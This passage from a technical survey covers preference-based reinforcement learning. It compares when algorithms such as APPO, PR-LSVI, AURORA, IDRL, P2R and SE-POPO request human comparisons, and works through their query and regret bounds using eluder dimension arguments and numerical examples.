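PR-LSVI and APPO seem to measure different things, but for linear rewards they measure the same one. The difference between two independent draws w and w′ has mean zero and covariance 2σ²Σ⁻¹. The product xᵀ(w − w′) is therefore a normally distributed number with mean zero and standard deviation

s = √2·σ·‖x‖

The average absolute value of such a number is s·√(2/π). Substituting s gives

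E |xᵀ(w − w′)| = √2·σ·‖x‖·√(2/π) = (2/√π)·σ·‖x‖ ≈ 1.13·σ·‖x‖

A threshold of ε in PR-LSVI is thus the same as a threshold of Γ = ε√π/(2σ) in APPO. The width of an ellipsoid, 2√β·‖x‖, is another multiple of the same norm. In the parcel example, 100 comparisons between trajectories that differed by one parcel left Σ at diag(101, 1). With σ and β both set to 1, the three measures are:

| Difference between the trajectories | APPO | PR-LSVI | Width of the ellipsoid |
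|---|---|---|---|
| One parcel | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| One vase | 1.00 | 1.13 | 2.00 |
| One parcel and one vase | 1.00 | 1.13 | 2.01 |

With the threshold Γ = 0.2, the agent asks about vases but no longer about parcels. Each comparison between trajectories that differ by one vase adds 1 to the vase entry of Σ. After 24 comparisons the entry is 25 and the norm is 0.2, so the agent stops asking. With Γ = 0.1 it would need 99 comparisons, which means that halving the threshold roughly quadruples the number of queries.

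The two algorithms still request different comparisons because they test different pairs. The equivalence also requires normally distributed draws. The posterior in PbTS can have any shape, and if its probability is concentrated in two separate regions, no single matrix describes the disagreement.

The oracle's answers have no direct effect on these triggers, because the matrix Σ in the formula records which pairs the agent has compared, not which trajectory won. The answers matter only through the trajectories the agent produces later. In the toy run, by contrast, a different label for A would have left different candidates in the set. When answers don't affect the uncertainty, an agent can choose many comparisons before it has seen any of the results. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, collect trajectory pairs in batches,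 which lets several people answer at the same time. They choose the comparisons by optimal experimental design, a statistical method for picking the measurements that will make an estimate most precise.

### Where to put the threshold

In P2R, the learner's tolerance determines the threshold. In PR-LSVI and PbTS, ε can be chosen freely to trade comparisons against regret. Ji and colleagues derive Γ from the gap Δ, the smallest nonzero amount by which any response falls short of the best one for its prompt. APPO's optimistic estimate of a response's advantage is too high by at most 2b‖x‖, where b is the size of the bonus for uncertainty, so they choose Γ to make 2bΓ less than Δ. If the rule does not ask for a comparison, ‖x‖ is at most Γ, and the response that looked best falls short of the true best by less than Δ. Since Δ is the smallest nonzero shortfall, that response must be one of the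 best.

So although APPO's trigger measures uncertainty about rewards, its threshold can be interpreted in terms of decisions. Setting the threshold this way requires knowing Δ. If Δ is unknown, Ji and colleagues suggest a grid search, though each trial would presumably need its own comparisons. *AERO* (2026), a method for language models, adapts its threshold to each batch.

For language models, Ji and colleagues replace the trigger because the rewards are no longer linear in known features. Their practical algorithm, ADPO, asks a person to compare two responses when the model predicts a small difference in reward between them, and otherwise trains on the model's own prediction. (The inequality in their formula points the other way, but this reading fits their explanation and their query counts, which rise with the threshold.) In the main experiment the threshold is 1.5, so a pair goes to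 a person when the predicted probability that the first response is preferred is between about 18% and 82%.

ADPO's test takes little compute, but it measures how close the forecast is to 50%, so it can't distinguish a lack of data from noise in the answers. ADPO would keep requesting comparisons for pairs like the two requests for clarification, however many answers it had, whereas APPO would stop once it had enough. ADPO can also make the opposite error. If the model wrongly predicts a large difference for an unfamiliar pair, ADPO trains on the wrong label without requesting a comparison.

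### Asking only when the decision is open

All of the triggers so far ask about differences in reward, even where the agent already knows what to do. Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries*, base the trigger on the decision. Their algorithm, AURORA, keeps a set of functions f(x, a, b), each of which gives the advantage of action a over action b in context x. A simple case is the difference between two rewards. The set is

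{f in F : sum over past queries of (f(x, a, b) − f_s(x, a, b))² ≤ β}

where F is the class of candidate functions and f_s is the function that the agent was using for its forecasts at the time of query s. When a context arrives, AURORA finds the best action under each function in the set and collects these actions in a list:

A_t = {best action in context x_t under f : f in the set}

If the list has more than one action, AURORA makes a query. If it has only one, the true function is in the set with high probability, so that action is optimal with high probability, and AURORA plays it without a query.

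The delivery robot shows the difference. Suppose a vase may cost 2, 3 or 5 parcels, and consider two choices:

| Choice | Advantage of the first option if a vase costs 2, 3 or 5 | Width | AURORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 parcels and a broken vase, or 4 parcels | −1, −2, −4 | 3 | No query |
| 7 parcels and a broken vase, or 3 parcels | 2, 1, −1 | 3 | Query |

The width is 3 for both choices, so a trigger based on width cannot distinguish them. In the first, the robot should leave the vase alone whatever the cost turns out to be, so a better estimate would not change its decision.

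AURORA would also need fewer comparisons in the toy run if the task were to choose the best of A, B and C. With ties broken alphabetically, the best trajectory is B under candidate 3 and A under the others, so AURORA would compare A with B. An exact answer would show that they are equally good, which leaves candidates 1 and 4. A is a best choice under both, so AURORA would stop after one exact answer, whereas P2R needs two. AURORA would not determine whether A is worth 1 or 0 relative to τ₀.

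AURORA also computes a width, but only after it has decided to query. The width is an upper limit on the regret of any action on the list, and AURORA keeps a running total of these widths. While the total is low, it draws both actions for the comparison uniformly from the list. Once the total is high, it favours actions with high estimated rewards. The two draws are independent, so when the list has two actions, half of the queries in the first phase compare an action with itself. Those answers carry no information about the rewards, so a practical version would presumably draw again.

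For tasks with several steps, Sekhari and colleagues run one copy of AURORA per step of the episode. At each step, the agent can ask an expert to compare two actions by how well the rest of the episode would go if the expert took over afterwards. An episode of H steps can therefore involve between zero and H queries.

### Near ties

A trigger based purely on the decision can request many comparisons to resolve a near tie. Suppose the comparisons so far have established that two actions differ in reward by 0.01, but not which is better. The width is only 0.02, so a trigger based on the width or the average disagreement would not request another comparison at any reasonable threshold. AURORA would request one because its list still contains both actions. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the better action wins 50.25% of comparisons. It would take about 108,000 answers for the majority to be right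 95% of the time, while choosing the wrong action would lose only 0.01 in reward per round.

Sekhari and colleagues rule out near ties by assuming that the best action beats every other by at least Δ in every context. The true function then scores the best action at least Δ above any rival, while a function that prefers the rival makes this difference zero or negative. If the set contains both functions, its width is at least Δ. AURORA therefore requests a comparison only when functions in the set disagree by a sizeable amount, and unlike APPO it does not need the value of Δ. AURORA also works without the assumption, but contexts with near ties can then add many queries.

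Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, handle near ties by considering both which policy is best and how much the policies differ in value. Their method, IDRL, draws reward functions from a posterior and finds a good policy for each, producing a short list of policies that could be optimal. It then takes the two policies on the list whose difference in value is most uncertain and picks the query expected to give the most information about that difference. If all the policies on the list have about the same value, little uncertainty remains for a query to remove.

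In an example from Lindner and colleagues, a robot collects food for a person whose tastes it doesn't know. It can ask the person to rate a cherry, a pear, an apple or some corn. Only two routes could be optimal. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the choice depends on the apple and the corn. Suppose the robot's beliefs about the four ratings are independent and each has a variance of 1. The difference in value between the routes then has a variance of 2. A rating for the cherry would leave it at 2, a rating for the apple would reduce it to 1, and ratings for both the apple and the corn would reduce it to 0. IDRL needs two queries, while a method that tries to learn every reward equally well would use four. In simulated driving and robot control, Lindner and colleagues report that IDRL performs similarly to or better than earlier methods with significantly fewer queries.

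*OPRIDE* (2026) applies a similar idea to an existing collection of trajectories. It builds a confidence set from the answers so far, lists the policies that could still be optimal, and picks the two whose values vary most across the set. The oracle then compares one trajectory from each. Both IDRL and *OPRIDE* choose the best available question without testing whether it is worth asking, so they also need a budget or a stopping rule.

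Decision-based rules tend to require more computation. AURORA has to determine which actions are best under some function in its set, and in a task with many steps IDRL has to solve a planning problem for each reward function it draws. Computing a width requires no planning. P2R couldn't use AURORA's test, because its learner needs an accurate reward for every trajectory it submits, including bad ones. Decision-based questions also teach the agent only about the choices it had at the time. If someone moved a wall so that the food robot could reach the pear, a robot that had asked only about the apple and the corn would have to ask again, while one that had learned all four ratings could plan a new route immediately.

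## Upper bounds on the number of comparisons

As in the toy run, the structure of the reward class limits how many labels P2R can need, however many episodes the agent runs. Wang and colleagues derive an upper bound on the number of comparisons using the eluder dimension, a measure of complexity. The number of episodes does not appear in the bound, but the constants are very large and the bound grows exponentially with the range of the rewards.

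### The eluder dimension

Russo and Van Roy (2013), in *Eluder Dimension and the Sample Complexity of Optimistic Exploration*, introduce the eluder dimension with the example of a politician who wants to hide her position from reporters. Each statement she makes must be new, meaning that it doesn't clearly follow from what she has already said. The eluder dimension is the number of statements she can make before the reporters can work out her position.

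Formally, take a class F of functions and an accuracy ε. An input x is ε-independent of the earlier inputs x₁, …, xₙ if F contains two functions f and f′ with

√(sum over i of (f(xᵢ) − f′(xᵢ))²) ≤ ε and |f(x) − f′(x)| > ε

These two functions nearly agree on all the earlier inputs but differ at x, so the earlier observations don't determine the value at x. The eluder dimension of F at accuracy ε is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some ε′ ≥ ε, every input is ε′-independent of the inputs before it.

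The class in the toy run has an eluder dimension of 2 at any accuracy below 1. Two of its members agree on A and disagree on B, but any two that agree on both A and B also agree on C. If the class contained all eight combinations of rewards, the dimension would be 3.

Osband and Van Roy point out that the dimension is at most n for a list of n possible inputs. A very simple class can come close to this limit. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 trajectories is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0. Each label of 0 rules out only one candidate, so the agent may need 999 labels to find the good trajectory. The VC dimension, a standard measure of complexity for learning from randomly drawn examples, is only 1 for this class. A learner that always predicts 0 is right on 99.9% of the trajectories, but this doesn't help it find the best one.

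For rewards that are linear in d features, the eluder dimension is of order d·ln(1/ε). The factor d arises because at most d vectors can be linearly independent, and the logarithm arises because rewards need to agree only approximately. Suppose the reward is w·x, where the single feature x and weight w both lie between −1 and 1, and let ε be 0.1. A trajectory with a small x constrains w only weakly, so one with a larger x can still be independent of it. This requires the new x² to exceed the sum of all the earlier squares, so the sum more than doubles each time. The first square must be above 0.0025, because two weights differ by at most 2, and no square can exceed 1. The longest sequence therefore has ten trajectories. Osband and Van Roy's general formula, which has explicit constants, gives an upper bound of about 35 for this case. They also show that rewards that are quadratic in d features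 have an eluder dimension of order d², up to logarithmic factors.

The unknown constant from the reference trajectory τ₀ adds only one feature to a linear class. For general classes, Wang and colleagues prove only that adding the constant raises the dimension from D to at most 216·H·D^1.5/ε, where they measure D at accuracy ε/2. With H = 10, ε = 0.1 and D = 5, this bound is about 240,000.

### Why P2R labels at most d trajectories

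From here on, d stands for the eluder dimension of the relative rewards r(τ) − r(τ₀) at accuracy ε₀. The proof assumes that every label P2R gets from the oracle is within ε₀/(4√d) of the true relative reward, which P2R can ensure by repeating each comparison often enough. It then goes as follows:

1. P2R queries the oracle about τ only if two functions in the confidence set disagree about its relative reward by at least 2ε₀. The truth cannot be close to both. Ignoring exact ties, at least one of them, say r, is wrong by more than ε₀ on τ.
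2. The function r is still in the set, so its squared distances from the earlier labels add up to at most ε₀²/4. The square root of this sum is at most ε₀/2. With up to d earlier labels, the errors in the labels themselves combine to at most √d·ε₀/(4√d) = ε₀/4. By the triangle inequality, r is within 3ε₀/4 of the truth on all the earlier labelled trajectories taken together.
3. The true reward function and r therefore nearly agree on those trajectories and disagree by more than ε₀ on τ. Both belong to the class, so τ is ε₀-independent of the earlier ones.
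4. The same is true of every trajectory that sets off the trigger. In order, these trajectories form a sequence of the kind that the eluder dimension measures, so there can be at most d of them.

If there were a (d + 1)th trajectory, it would have d accurately labelled predecessors, and steps 1 to 3 would apply to it too. The sequence would then exceed the maximum possible length.

The proof holds however the learner chooses trajectories. A learner that tried to set off the trigger as often as possible could do so d times, but an ordinary learner may do so less often.

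### What each label costs

The remaining question is how many comparisons a label needs. Let α be the smallest slope of the link function, which is 1/κ in the earlier notation, and let δ′ be the accepted risk that a given label is too inaccurate. As shown earlier, after m comparisons the error in a label is at most (2/α)·√(ln(2/δ′)/m). Setting this equal to ε₀/(4√d) and solving for m gives

m = 64·d·ln(2/δ′)/(α²ε₀²)

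With at most d labels, the total is at most

d·m = 64·d²·ln(2/δ′)/(α²ε₀²)

The threshold ε₀ is g/2, where g is the reward error that the learner can tolerate, so P2R makes at most d²/(α²g²) queries, up to constants and logarithms. One factor of d is the number of trajectories that need labels. The other arises because small errors in d labels add up, so each label must be more accurate when there are more of them. Wang and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − 2δ, this many queries are enough to find an ε-optimal policy, and that the agent needs no more episodes than the same learner would need with visible rewards.

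The constants make the bound useless for planning an actual study. With d = 5, ε₀ = 0.1, δ′ = 0.01 and reward differences of at most 1 (so that α is 0.197), m is about 4.4 million comparisons per trajectory, and five trajectories could need 22 million. At four seconds per answer, the comparisons for one trajectory would take about 4,900 hours.

Two easy changes to the proof reduce m. The sharper standard form of Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a win rate can stray from its true value, halves m. The proof also counts the error in the win rate twice, once for the win rate itself and once for its conversion to a label. The second count is unnecessary because moving a win rate into the range of possible values never takes it further from its true value. Dropping it divides m by another four, which leaves about 550,000. Calculating m from the actual spread of the win rate, for two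 trajectories of similar value, gives about 210,000. The remaining comparisons are needed because the proof requires an accuracy of about 0.011 in this example.

An easy problem can require far fewer comparisons than the bound. For the toy run, with d = 2, ε₀ = 0.25 and δ′ = 0.05, the formula gives about 195,000 comparisons per trajectory. But the candidates in that class assign each trajectory a relative reward of either 0 or 1, so the oracle picks it either 50% or 73% of the time, and about 50 answers distinguish these two cases with 95% reliability. The bound is much larger because the theorem also has to cover classes whose members are much closer together.

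### Episodes and queries in small finite problems

In a problem with S states and A actions, the agent can learn the reward of each state and action separately, and d is about SA. Wang and colleagues combine P2R with UCBVI-BF, an optimistic algorithm for such problems, and let the oracle compare single steps. Without constants and logarithms, their bounds are:

| | Episodes | Queries |
|---|---|---|
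| Bound | H³SA/ε² | H²S²A²/(α²ε²) |
| S = 10, A = 4, H = 10, ε = 0.5 | 160,000 | 17 million |

In this example, the bound on queries is about 100 times the bound on episodes. This ratio, SA/(Hα²), doesn't depend on ε, because both bounds grow with 1/ε². P2R's query count doesn't increase if a learner wastes episodes, but a learner that needs more episodes because it aims for a better policy also needs more accurate rewards. For tabular rewards, the theorem therefore doesn't show that P2R makes fewer than one query per episode. The theorem is more favourable to P2R when episodes are long and the reward depends on a few features, since d can then be far smaller than SA.

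The reinforcement learning algorithm used with P2R determines the number of episodes. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, Zhang, Wei and Ying (2024) list a bound of H⁴SA/ε² episodes for P2R with Q-learning, which doesn't build a model of the environment, and the same bound for Q-learning with visible rewards.

### P-OMLE: fewer comparisons per label, but one in every round

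P-OMLE adapts an optimistic algorithm called OMLE to comparisons. The alternative is to leave OMLE almost unchanged and let P2R supply its rewards. That combination has a query bound of order d³/(α²ε²), because OMLE tolerates a reward error of only about ε/√d, which contributes a third factor of d. For P-OMLE, Wang and colleagues prove the bound

H²·d_P·n²·ln|P|/ε² + H²·d·ln|R|/(α²ε²)

Here P is the class of environment models, d_P measures its complexity, and n is the number of exploration policies per round, which is often 1. The bound is linear in d because P-OMLE uses no comparisons just to make a label accurate. It adds each comparison directly to the log-likelihood, and a trajectory whose own reward remains uncertain still helps to narrow the confidence set.

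The tradeoff is that the number of queries now depends on how hard the environment is to learn, because P-OMLE queries the oracle in every round, including rounds in which the agent mainly needs to learn where its actions lead. For example, if a robot in an unfamiliar building has already learned exactly how its owner values parcels and vases, P-OMLE would still request a comparison after every trip, while P2R would stop requesting them.

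P-OMLE's bound depends better on d than P2R's, but it also has a factor of H²·ln|R| that P2R's lacks. With H = 10, a million candidate reward functions and d = 20, the reward part of P-OMLE's bound is about 27,600/(α²ε²), compared with 8,000/(α²ε²) for P2R. For the same H and |R|, P-OMLE's is smaller once d exceeds 37. For linear rewards, ln|R| is replaced by the logarithm of a covering number, which grows with the number of features, so P-OMLE's bound is in effect quadratic in d.

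It seems possible to combine the advantages of both. For an agent that observes noisy rewards, Russo and Van Roy prove that the width at the chosen input exceeds ε at most

(4β/ε² + 1)·(eluder dimension at accuracy ε)

times, where β is the radius of the set. An agent could keep P2R's trigger and the log-likelihood set, and repeat a comparison only until the width for that trajectory falls below the threshold. Converting the radius from win probabilities to rewards costs a factor of 1/α². The same count would then limit the queries to order d·ln|R|/(α²g²), ignoring logarithms, with no term for the environment.

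### Rankings instead of pairs

A person could also rank K trajectories at once. Wang and colleagues analyse such K-wise comparisons under the Plackett-Luce model, in which the oracle picks the top trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, then picks the next from the rest in the same way, and so on. For K = 2, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

In this model, the orders within two pairs are independent if the pairs share no trajectory. P2R can therefore fill half of the list with copies of τ and the other half with copies of τ₀, so that one ranking gives K/2 independent comparisons of the two trajectories. The number of queries falls by a factor of K/2, up to the point where a single ranking is enough for a label. With K = 10, the 4.4 million comparisons in the example above would become about 880,000 rankings.

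Wang and colleagues suspect that this benefit is an artefact of the ranking model, and they leave the search for a more suitable one open. A person who sees five copies of one clip and five of another will probably put all five copies of the preferred clip first. The bound also counts a ranking of ten trajectories as one query, although ranking ten takes a person longer than comparing two. Lists of different trajectories would be more natural, and P-OMLE could use them because its log-likelihood doesn't require repeated comparisons of the same pair.

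### Exponential growth with the reward range

Because the logistic curve flattens, the factor 1/α² grows quickly with the range of the rewards. The last column below gives m for the earlier example, with d = 5, ε₀ = 0.1 and δ′ = 0.01:

| Largest reward difference | Chance that the worse trajectory wins | Smallest slope α | 1/α² | Comparisons per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 0.197 | 26 | 4.4 million |
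| 5 | 0.7% | 0.00665 | 22,600 | 3.8 billion |
| 10 | 0.005% | 0.0000454 | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 8.2 × 10¹³ |

If each step has a reward between 0 and 1, the total rewards of two ten-step trajectories can differ by as much as 10, while the rewards of two single steps differ by at most 1. Large differences also arise with language models. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, give the example of a question with only one correct answer, where a person would almost always prefer the right response to a wrong one.

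Part of the growth comes from the proof. Hoeffding's inequality allows for as much noise as a fair coin has, but comparisons in which the oracle strongly favors one trajectory are less noisy. If the oracle picks a trajectory with probability p, the variance of its answer is p(1 − p), which equals the slope of the logistic function at that point. The typical error in a label is therefore about 1/√(αm), whereas the proof allows for an error proportional to 1/(α√m). Using the actual variance would make the required number of comparisons proportional to 1/α instead of 1/α². For a range of 10, this would reduce the factor from 4.9 × 10⁸ to 22,000.

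*Second Order Bounds for Contextual Bandits with Function Approximation* (Pacchiano, 2025) gives a similar result for agents that see noisy rewards. In older bounds, the main term depends on the largest possible reward even if there is almost no noise. Pacchiano's main term shrinks with the variance of the noise, and the algorithm doesn't need to know the variance in advance. The paper also cites lower bounds by other researchers showing that, even when rewards are visible, the regret of any algorithm must grow with the eluder dimension for some function classes, up to a limit set by the number of actions.

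P2R actually needs the extra comparisons implied by the remaining factor of 1/α, because it compares every trajectory with τ₀. Suppose the agent has become good at its task and must determine whether a trajectory is worth 9 or 10 more than τ₀. The trajectory loses to τ₀ about once in 8,100 comparisons if the difference is 9 and about once in 22,000 if it is 10. Telling these apart with 95% reliability takes roughly 150,000 comparisons. If the agent instead compares one trajectory of each kind directly, the majority of 11 answers picks the better one 95% of the time.

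### Comparing with better opponents

Chen and colleagues use this to remove the exponential factor. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, trains a language model over several intervals. Within an interval, one response in each comparison comes from the model in training and the other from a fixed earlier version, the sampler. At the end of the interval, the trained model becomes the new sampler. SE-POPO explores by favouring policies that might have a high win rate against the sampler, whereas earlier optimistic algorithms favour policies that might have a high reward.

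Let y be a response from the model in training, y′ a response from the sampler, y* the best response, and R the largest possible reward difference. If y is at most 1 better than y′, then

r*(y*) − r*(y) ≤ 20·R·[P(y* beats y′) − P(y beats y′)]

With R = 10, a response whose win rate is 0.01 below the best response's has a reward at most 2 lower. Without the condition on y, no such inequality could hold with a moderate constant. If the rewards of y and y* were 9 and 10 above that of y′, their win rates against y′ would differ by only 0.00008.

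The condition can fail when the model has improved a lot on its sampler. The next interval then starts with a sampler that is better by about 1, and there is room for only about R such improvements. SE-POPO therefore needs a number of comparisons that is polynomial in R. According to Chen and colleagues, it is the first algorithm for online RLHF with such a guarantee, and earlier researchers had conjectured that the exponential factor might be unavoidable. In their experiments, SE-POPO did better than methods with and without active exploration. The result doesn't carry over directly to P2R, because P2R needs an accurate reward for every trajectory, not just good ones.

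BSAD, the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues, does not depend on the slope. It asks a person which of two batches of M trajectories is better on average, and assumes that the answer is always right. Noiseless comparisons of single trajectories can make the best policy impossible to identify, but comparing the averages of large enough batches shows which action has the higher expected reward. BSAD makes at most one query for every 2M episodes. M has to be of order D²/Δ², where D is the largest trajectory reward and Δ is the smallest amount by which a wrong action falls short of the best one. With D = 10 and Δ = 0.5, M is about 400 before constants, so a person would have to look at 800 trajectories to answer one query. Zhang and colleagues consider batches no harder to judge than single trajectories as long as they are not unbearably large, which seems optimistic for batches of this size.

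### A dimension that takes the slope into account

The exponential factor can also enter through the eluder dimension. In the P2R proof, the dimension d describes the rewards, and α appears when P2R converts win rates into labels. One can instead apply the dimension to the win probabilities, which the agent observes. For a linear reward passed through a curved link function, Russo and Van Roy obtain a dimension of order d·ρ², again ignoring logarithms. Here d is the number of features, and ρ is the ratio of the link function's largest slope to its smallest. For the logistic function and a range of 10, ρ² is about 30 million. Ben Yahmed and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Bakhtiari and colleagues that any eluder dimension covering the whole class at once must depend on κ.

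Ben Yahmed and colleagues therefore define a dimension around the true reward function. A pair of actions z counts as independent of earlier pairs if some candidate fits those pairs nearly as well as the truth, as measured by the log-loss, and satisfies

σ′(Δ*(z))·(Δ*(z) − Δ(z))² > ε²

Here Δ*(z) is the true difference in reward between the two actions, Δ(z) is the difference under the candidate reward function, and σ′ is the slope of the logistic function. An error of 1 in the reward difference contributes 0.25 if the actions are equally good and 0.000045 if one is better by 10. Errors on the flat part of the curve, which comparisons can hardly detect, therefore contribute very little. For linear rewards, this dimension is of order d·ln(1/ε), with no factor of κ.

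Their algorithm, GINOP, picks the two actions with the highest sum of estimated rewards plus the width for the pair. The sum draws both actions towards the best one, where the curve is steepest, and the width keeps them different while there is something to learn. For linear rewards, the total reward lost over T rounds is at most of order

2d√T + κd³

The exponential constant κ no longer multiplies the term that grows with T, so comparisons are as informative as visible rewards in the long run. But with d = 5 and a range of 10, κd³ is about 2.8 million, and the growing term, 2d√T, does not overtake it until about 76 billion rounds. With a range of 1, it does so after about 4,000 rounds. GINOP's guarantee therefore seems much more useful for moderate ranges, although these figures ignore constants and logarithms.

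In simulations with 30 actions and 2,000 rounds, GINOP lost less reward than most of the algorithms that Ben Yahmed and colleagues compared it with. MR-LPF, a method for kernel rewards that also avoids the dependence on κ, performed about as well as GINOP. Because GINOP queries the oracle in every round, its bound limits the number of rounds the agent needs but doesn't show how many of those queries the agent could have skipped.

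## The trade-off between comparisons and regret

P2R's bound limits the number of comparisons an agent needs to find a good policy, but it doesn't cover the regret the agent accumulates while learning. If the agent does real work during that time, such as answering users' prompts, every poor choice is a loss, and skipping queries can add to it. Suppose the agent skips a query because the plausible reward functions disagree by less than ε. It then acts on an estimate that may be wrong by about ε, so it may pick an option that is worse by that much. It also learns nothing about the reward in that round, so it can make the same mistake again. Over T rounds, the loss can reach εT.

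### What PR-LSVI and PbTS guarantee

Wu and Sun prove a bound of this form for PR-LSVI, their algorithm for linear rewards, which makes a query when the average disagreement exceeds ε. Up to constants and logarithms, and with high probability,

Regret ≤ εT√d + d³H^(5/2)γ√T + d^(17/2)H^(11/2)γ³

Queries ≤ d⁴γ⁴/ε²

Here d is the number of features, H is the length of an episode, and γ is √(κ + B²), where B bounds the length of the weight vector. The theorem also assumes that the environment's transitions are linear in the same features. The first term of the regret comes from skipped queries. The other two remain even if the agent makes a query in every round, because it still has to explore.

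A proof by Ji and colleagues for APPO shows where the 1/ε² comes from. Each query makes similar pairs less uncertain, so the squared norms ‖x‖² of all the queried feature differences add up to at most about 2d times a logarithm. If every queried pair has a norm above Γ, each adds at least Γ² to this sum, which limits the number of queries to about 2d/Γ² times the logarithm. For PR-LSVI, Γ is proportional to ε/(γ√d), so the same argument gives d²γ²/ε² queries, which is lower than the theorem's bound. Wu and Sun acknowledge that the dependence on d and H may be loose.

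To see the trade-off, set ε = T^(−b) for some b between 0 and 1/2. Regret then grows as T^(1−b) and queries as T^(2b). For a million rounds, and with all other factors ignored, this gives:

| b | Threshold ε | Queries | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 1/4 | 0.032 | 1,000 | 31,600 |
| 1/3 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1/2 | 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

Halving the regret takes four times as many comparisons. The best balance depends on how heavily comparisons are weighted against regret. If one comparison counts as much as one unit of lost reward, the total loss is εT + 1/ε², which is lowest at ε = (2/T)^(1/3). For a million rounds, this means about 6,300 comparisons and a regret of about 12,600. The minimum total loss grows as T^(2/3). Ji and colleagues cite a guarantee of the same order, by Tucker and colleagues (2023), for bandits in which the agent incurs a penalty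 for observing a reward.

The table shows only how the bounds grow, not how large they are. With d = 5 and H = 10, the last term of the regret bound is about 9 × 10¹⁷, but the agent's regret over a million rounds can be at most 20 million. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing for such a problem until T is many orders of magnitude larger than a million.

For PbTS, which handles general reward classes, Wu and Sun bound the average regret and the average number of queries over the prior, so an unlucky reward function could cost more. The regret is again about εT plus terms that grow as √T. The number of queries is at most the smaller of

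κ²·D₂·ln N/ε² and κ·D₁·√(T·ln N)/ε

N is related to the covering number, and D₂ is the eluder dimension of the reward differences. D₁ is a variant of D₂ that sums absolute instead of squared differences, and it is never larger than D₂. Ignoring other factors, with b = 1/4 and a million rounds, the second bound is smaller only if D₁ is less than about a thirtieth of D₂. Unlike P-OMLE's bound, neither bound has a term for learning the environment.

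### Why fewer queries mean more regret

Sekhari and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve this trade-off's dependence on T. Any algorithm that keeps its regret to order T^(1−b) on every problem must make at least on the order of T^(2b) queries on some problem. With A actions, any algorithm has regret of at least order √(AT) on some problem, however many queries it makes.

The proof starts with an ordinary bandit in which every action pays 0 or 1, and the agent decides in each round whether to look at the payoff:

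1. Take two bandits that differ in a single action. In the first, this action pays Δ less on average than the best one. In the second, it pays Δ more than any other.
2. An agent that picks the action in more than half of the rounds loses at least TΔ/2 in the first bandit. An agent that picks it less often loses at least TΔ/2 in the second. To keep its regret low in both, the agent has to tell them apart.
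3. Only the payoffs of this action carry any information about which bandit it is, and only when the agent looks. Each look provides an amount of information proportional to Δ², so the agent needs about 1/Δ² looks.
4. Choose Δ of order T^(−b), just large enough that confusing the two bandits would violate the regret guarantee. The number of looks is then of order T^(2b).

For example, suppose the best of the other actions has an average reward of 0.5, and the action in question has an average reward of either 0.4 or 0.6. If the agent must keep its regret below 10,000 over a million rounds, the inequalities in the proof require at least 23 observations of that action. If the two possible averages are instead 0.49 and 0.51 and the regret limit is 1,000, they require about 2,300. Reducing both the regret limit and the gap from 0.5 by a factor of ten therefore requires about a hundred times as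 many observations.

To extend the result to comparisons, Sekhari and colleagues let the bandit agent simulate a comparison oracle. The agent tries two actions and declares the one with the higher payoff the winner, flipping a coin if they tie. The first action then wins with probability (1 + Δ′)/2, where Δ′ is the difference in average payoff, which is the linear link function. If a comparison-based algorithm could do better than the trade-off allows, the bandit agent could do so too by running it on these simulated comparisons, which the first part of the proof rules out. *Lipschitz Dueling Bandits over Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) uses the same reduction for continuous actions, where regret is at least of order T^((z+1)/(z+2)) and z measures how many actions are nearly optimal. With z = 1 and a million rounds, this is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for √T.

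### When one action is clearly best

In the hard problem, the gap Δ between the best action and the rest shrinks as T grows. If Δ is fixed, an agent can avoid the trade-off. Once its estimation errors are smaller than Δ, it can no longer mistake a worse action for the best one, so it can skip further comparisons without adding regret.

AURORA, which makes a query only when more than one action might be best, takes advantage of this without knowing Δ. As shown earlier, its confidence set has a width of at least Δ whenever it makes a query, and the eluder dimension d limits how often that can happen. Sekhari and colleagues prove that, up to logarithms,

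Regret ≤ the smaller of √(ATβ) and A²β²d/Δ

Queries ≤ the smaller of T and A³β³d²/Δ²

where β is the radius of the confidence set, which typically grows only logarithmically with T. If A and β are ignored, d = 5 and Δ = 0.1 give a regret of 50 and 2,500 queries, whether the agent runs for a million rounds or a billion. If the gap is tiny, the first regret bound still applies, so AURORA never does much worse than an agent that ignores the gap.

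The factor d² comes from AURORA's second phase, which starts once the running total of widths reaches √(AT/β). This total never exceeds about A²βd/Δ, so if T is large enough, the second phase never begins and the proof gives a smaller bound of about A²βd/Δ² queries. If T is smaller, it is below A³β³d²/Δ², so even querying in every round would satisfy the theorem's bound. Sekhari and colleagues conjecture that the dependence on d can be improved, and their proof already improves it when T is large.

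When the agent learns from an expert's comparisons of actions in tasks with H steps, both bounds grow by a factor of H. The agent can also outperform the expert, because the action that wins these comparisons may be better than the one the expert would have taken.

For rewards that are linear in d features, Ji and colleagues prove that APPO has regret of order d²/Δ and makes on the order of d²/Δ² queries, neither of which grows with T. The threshold Γ has to be of order Δ/√d because the error of the estimate grows with √d, and the counting argument above then gives d/Γ² = d²/Δ² queries. Only rounds with a query add to the regret. The stated bound leaves out the effect of the link function. In the proof, Γ is also proportional to the link function's smallest slope, which multiplies the number of queries by κ², so APPO's bound also grows exponentially with the range of the rewards.

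APPO's threshold depends on the gap Δ, so setting it requires a guess at Δ. If the guess is half the true gap, the agent makes about four times as many queries as it needs, and if it is twice the true gap, the agent may stop querying too early. With a true gap of 0.1, stopping too early could lose 0.1 in every remaining round, or up to 100,000 over a million rounds.

There are three further reservations about APPO's result:

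- Its regret counts only the first of the two responses, on the grounds that users pick the response they prefer. The second is a uniformly random response, even in rounds without a query. If random responses fall short by 0.5 on average, counting them would add 500,000 to the regret over a million rounds. An agent could avoid much of this by showing a second response only when it makes a query.
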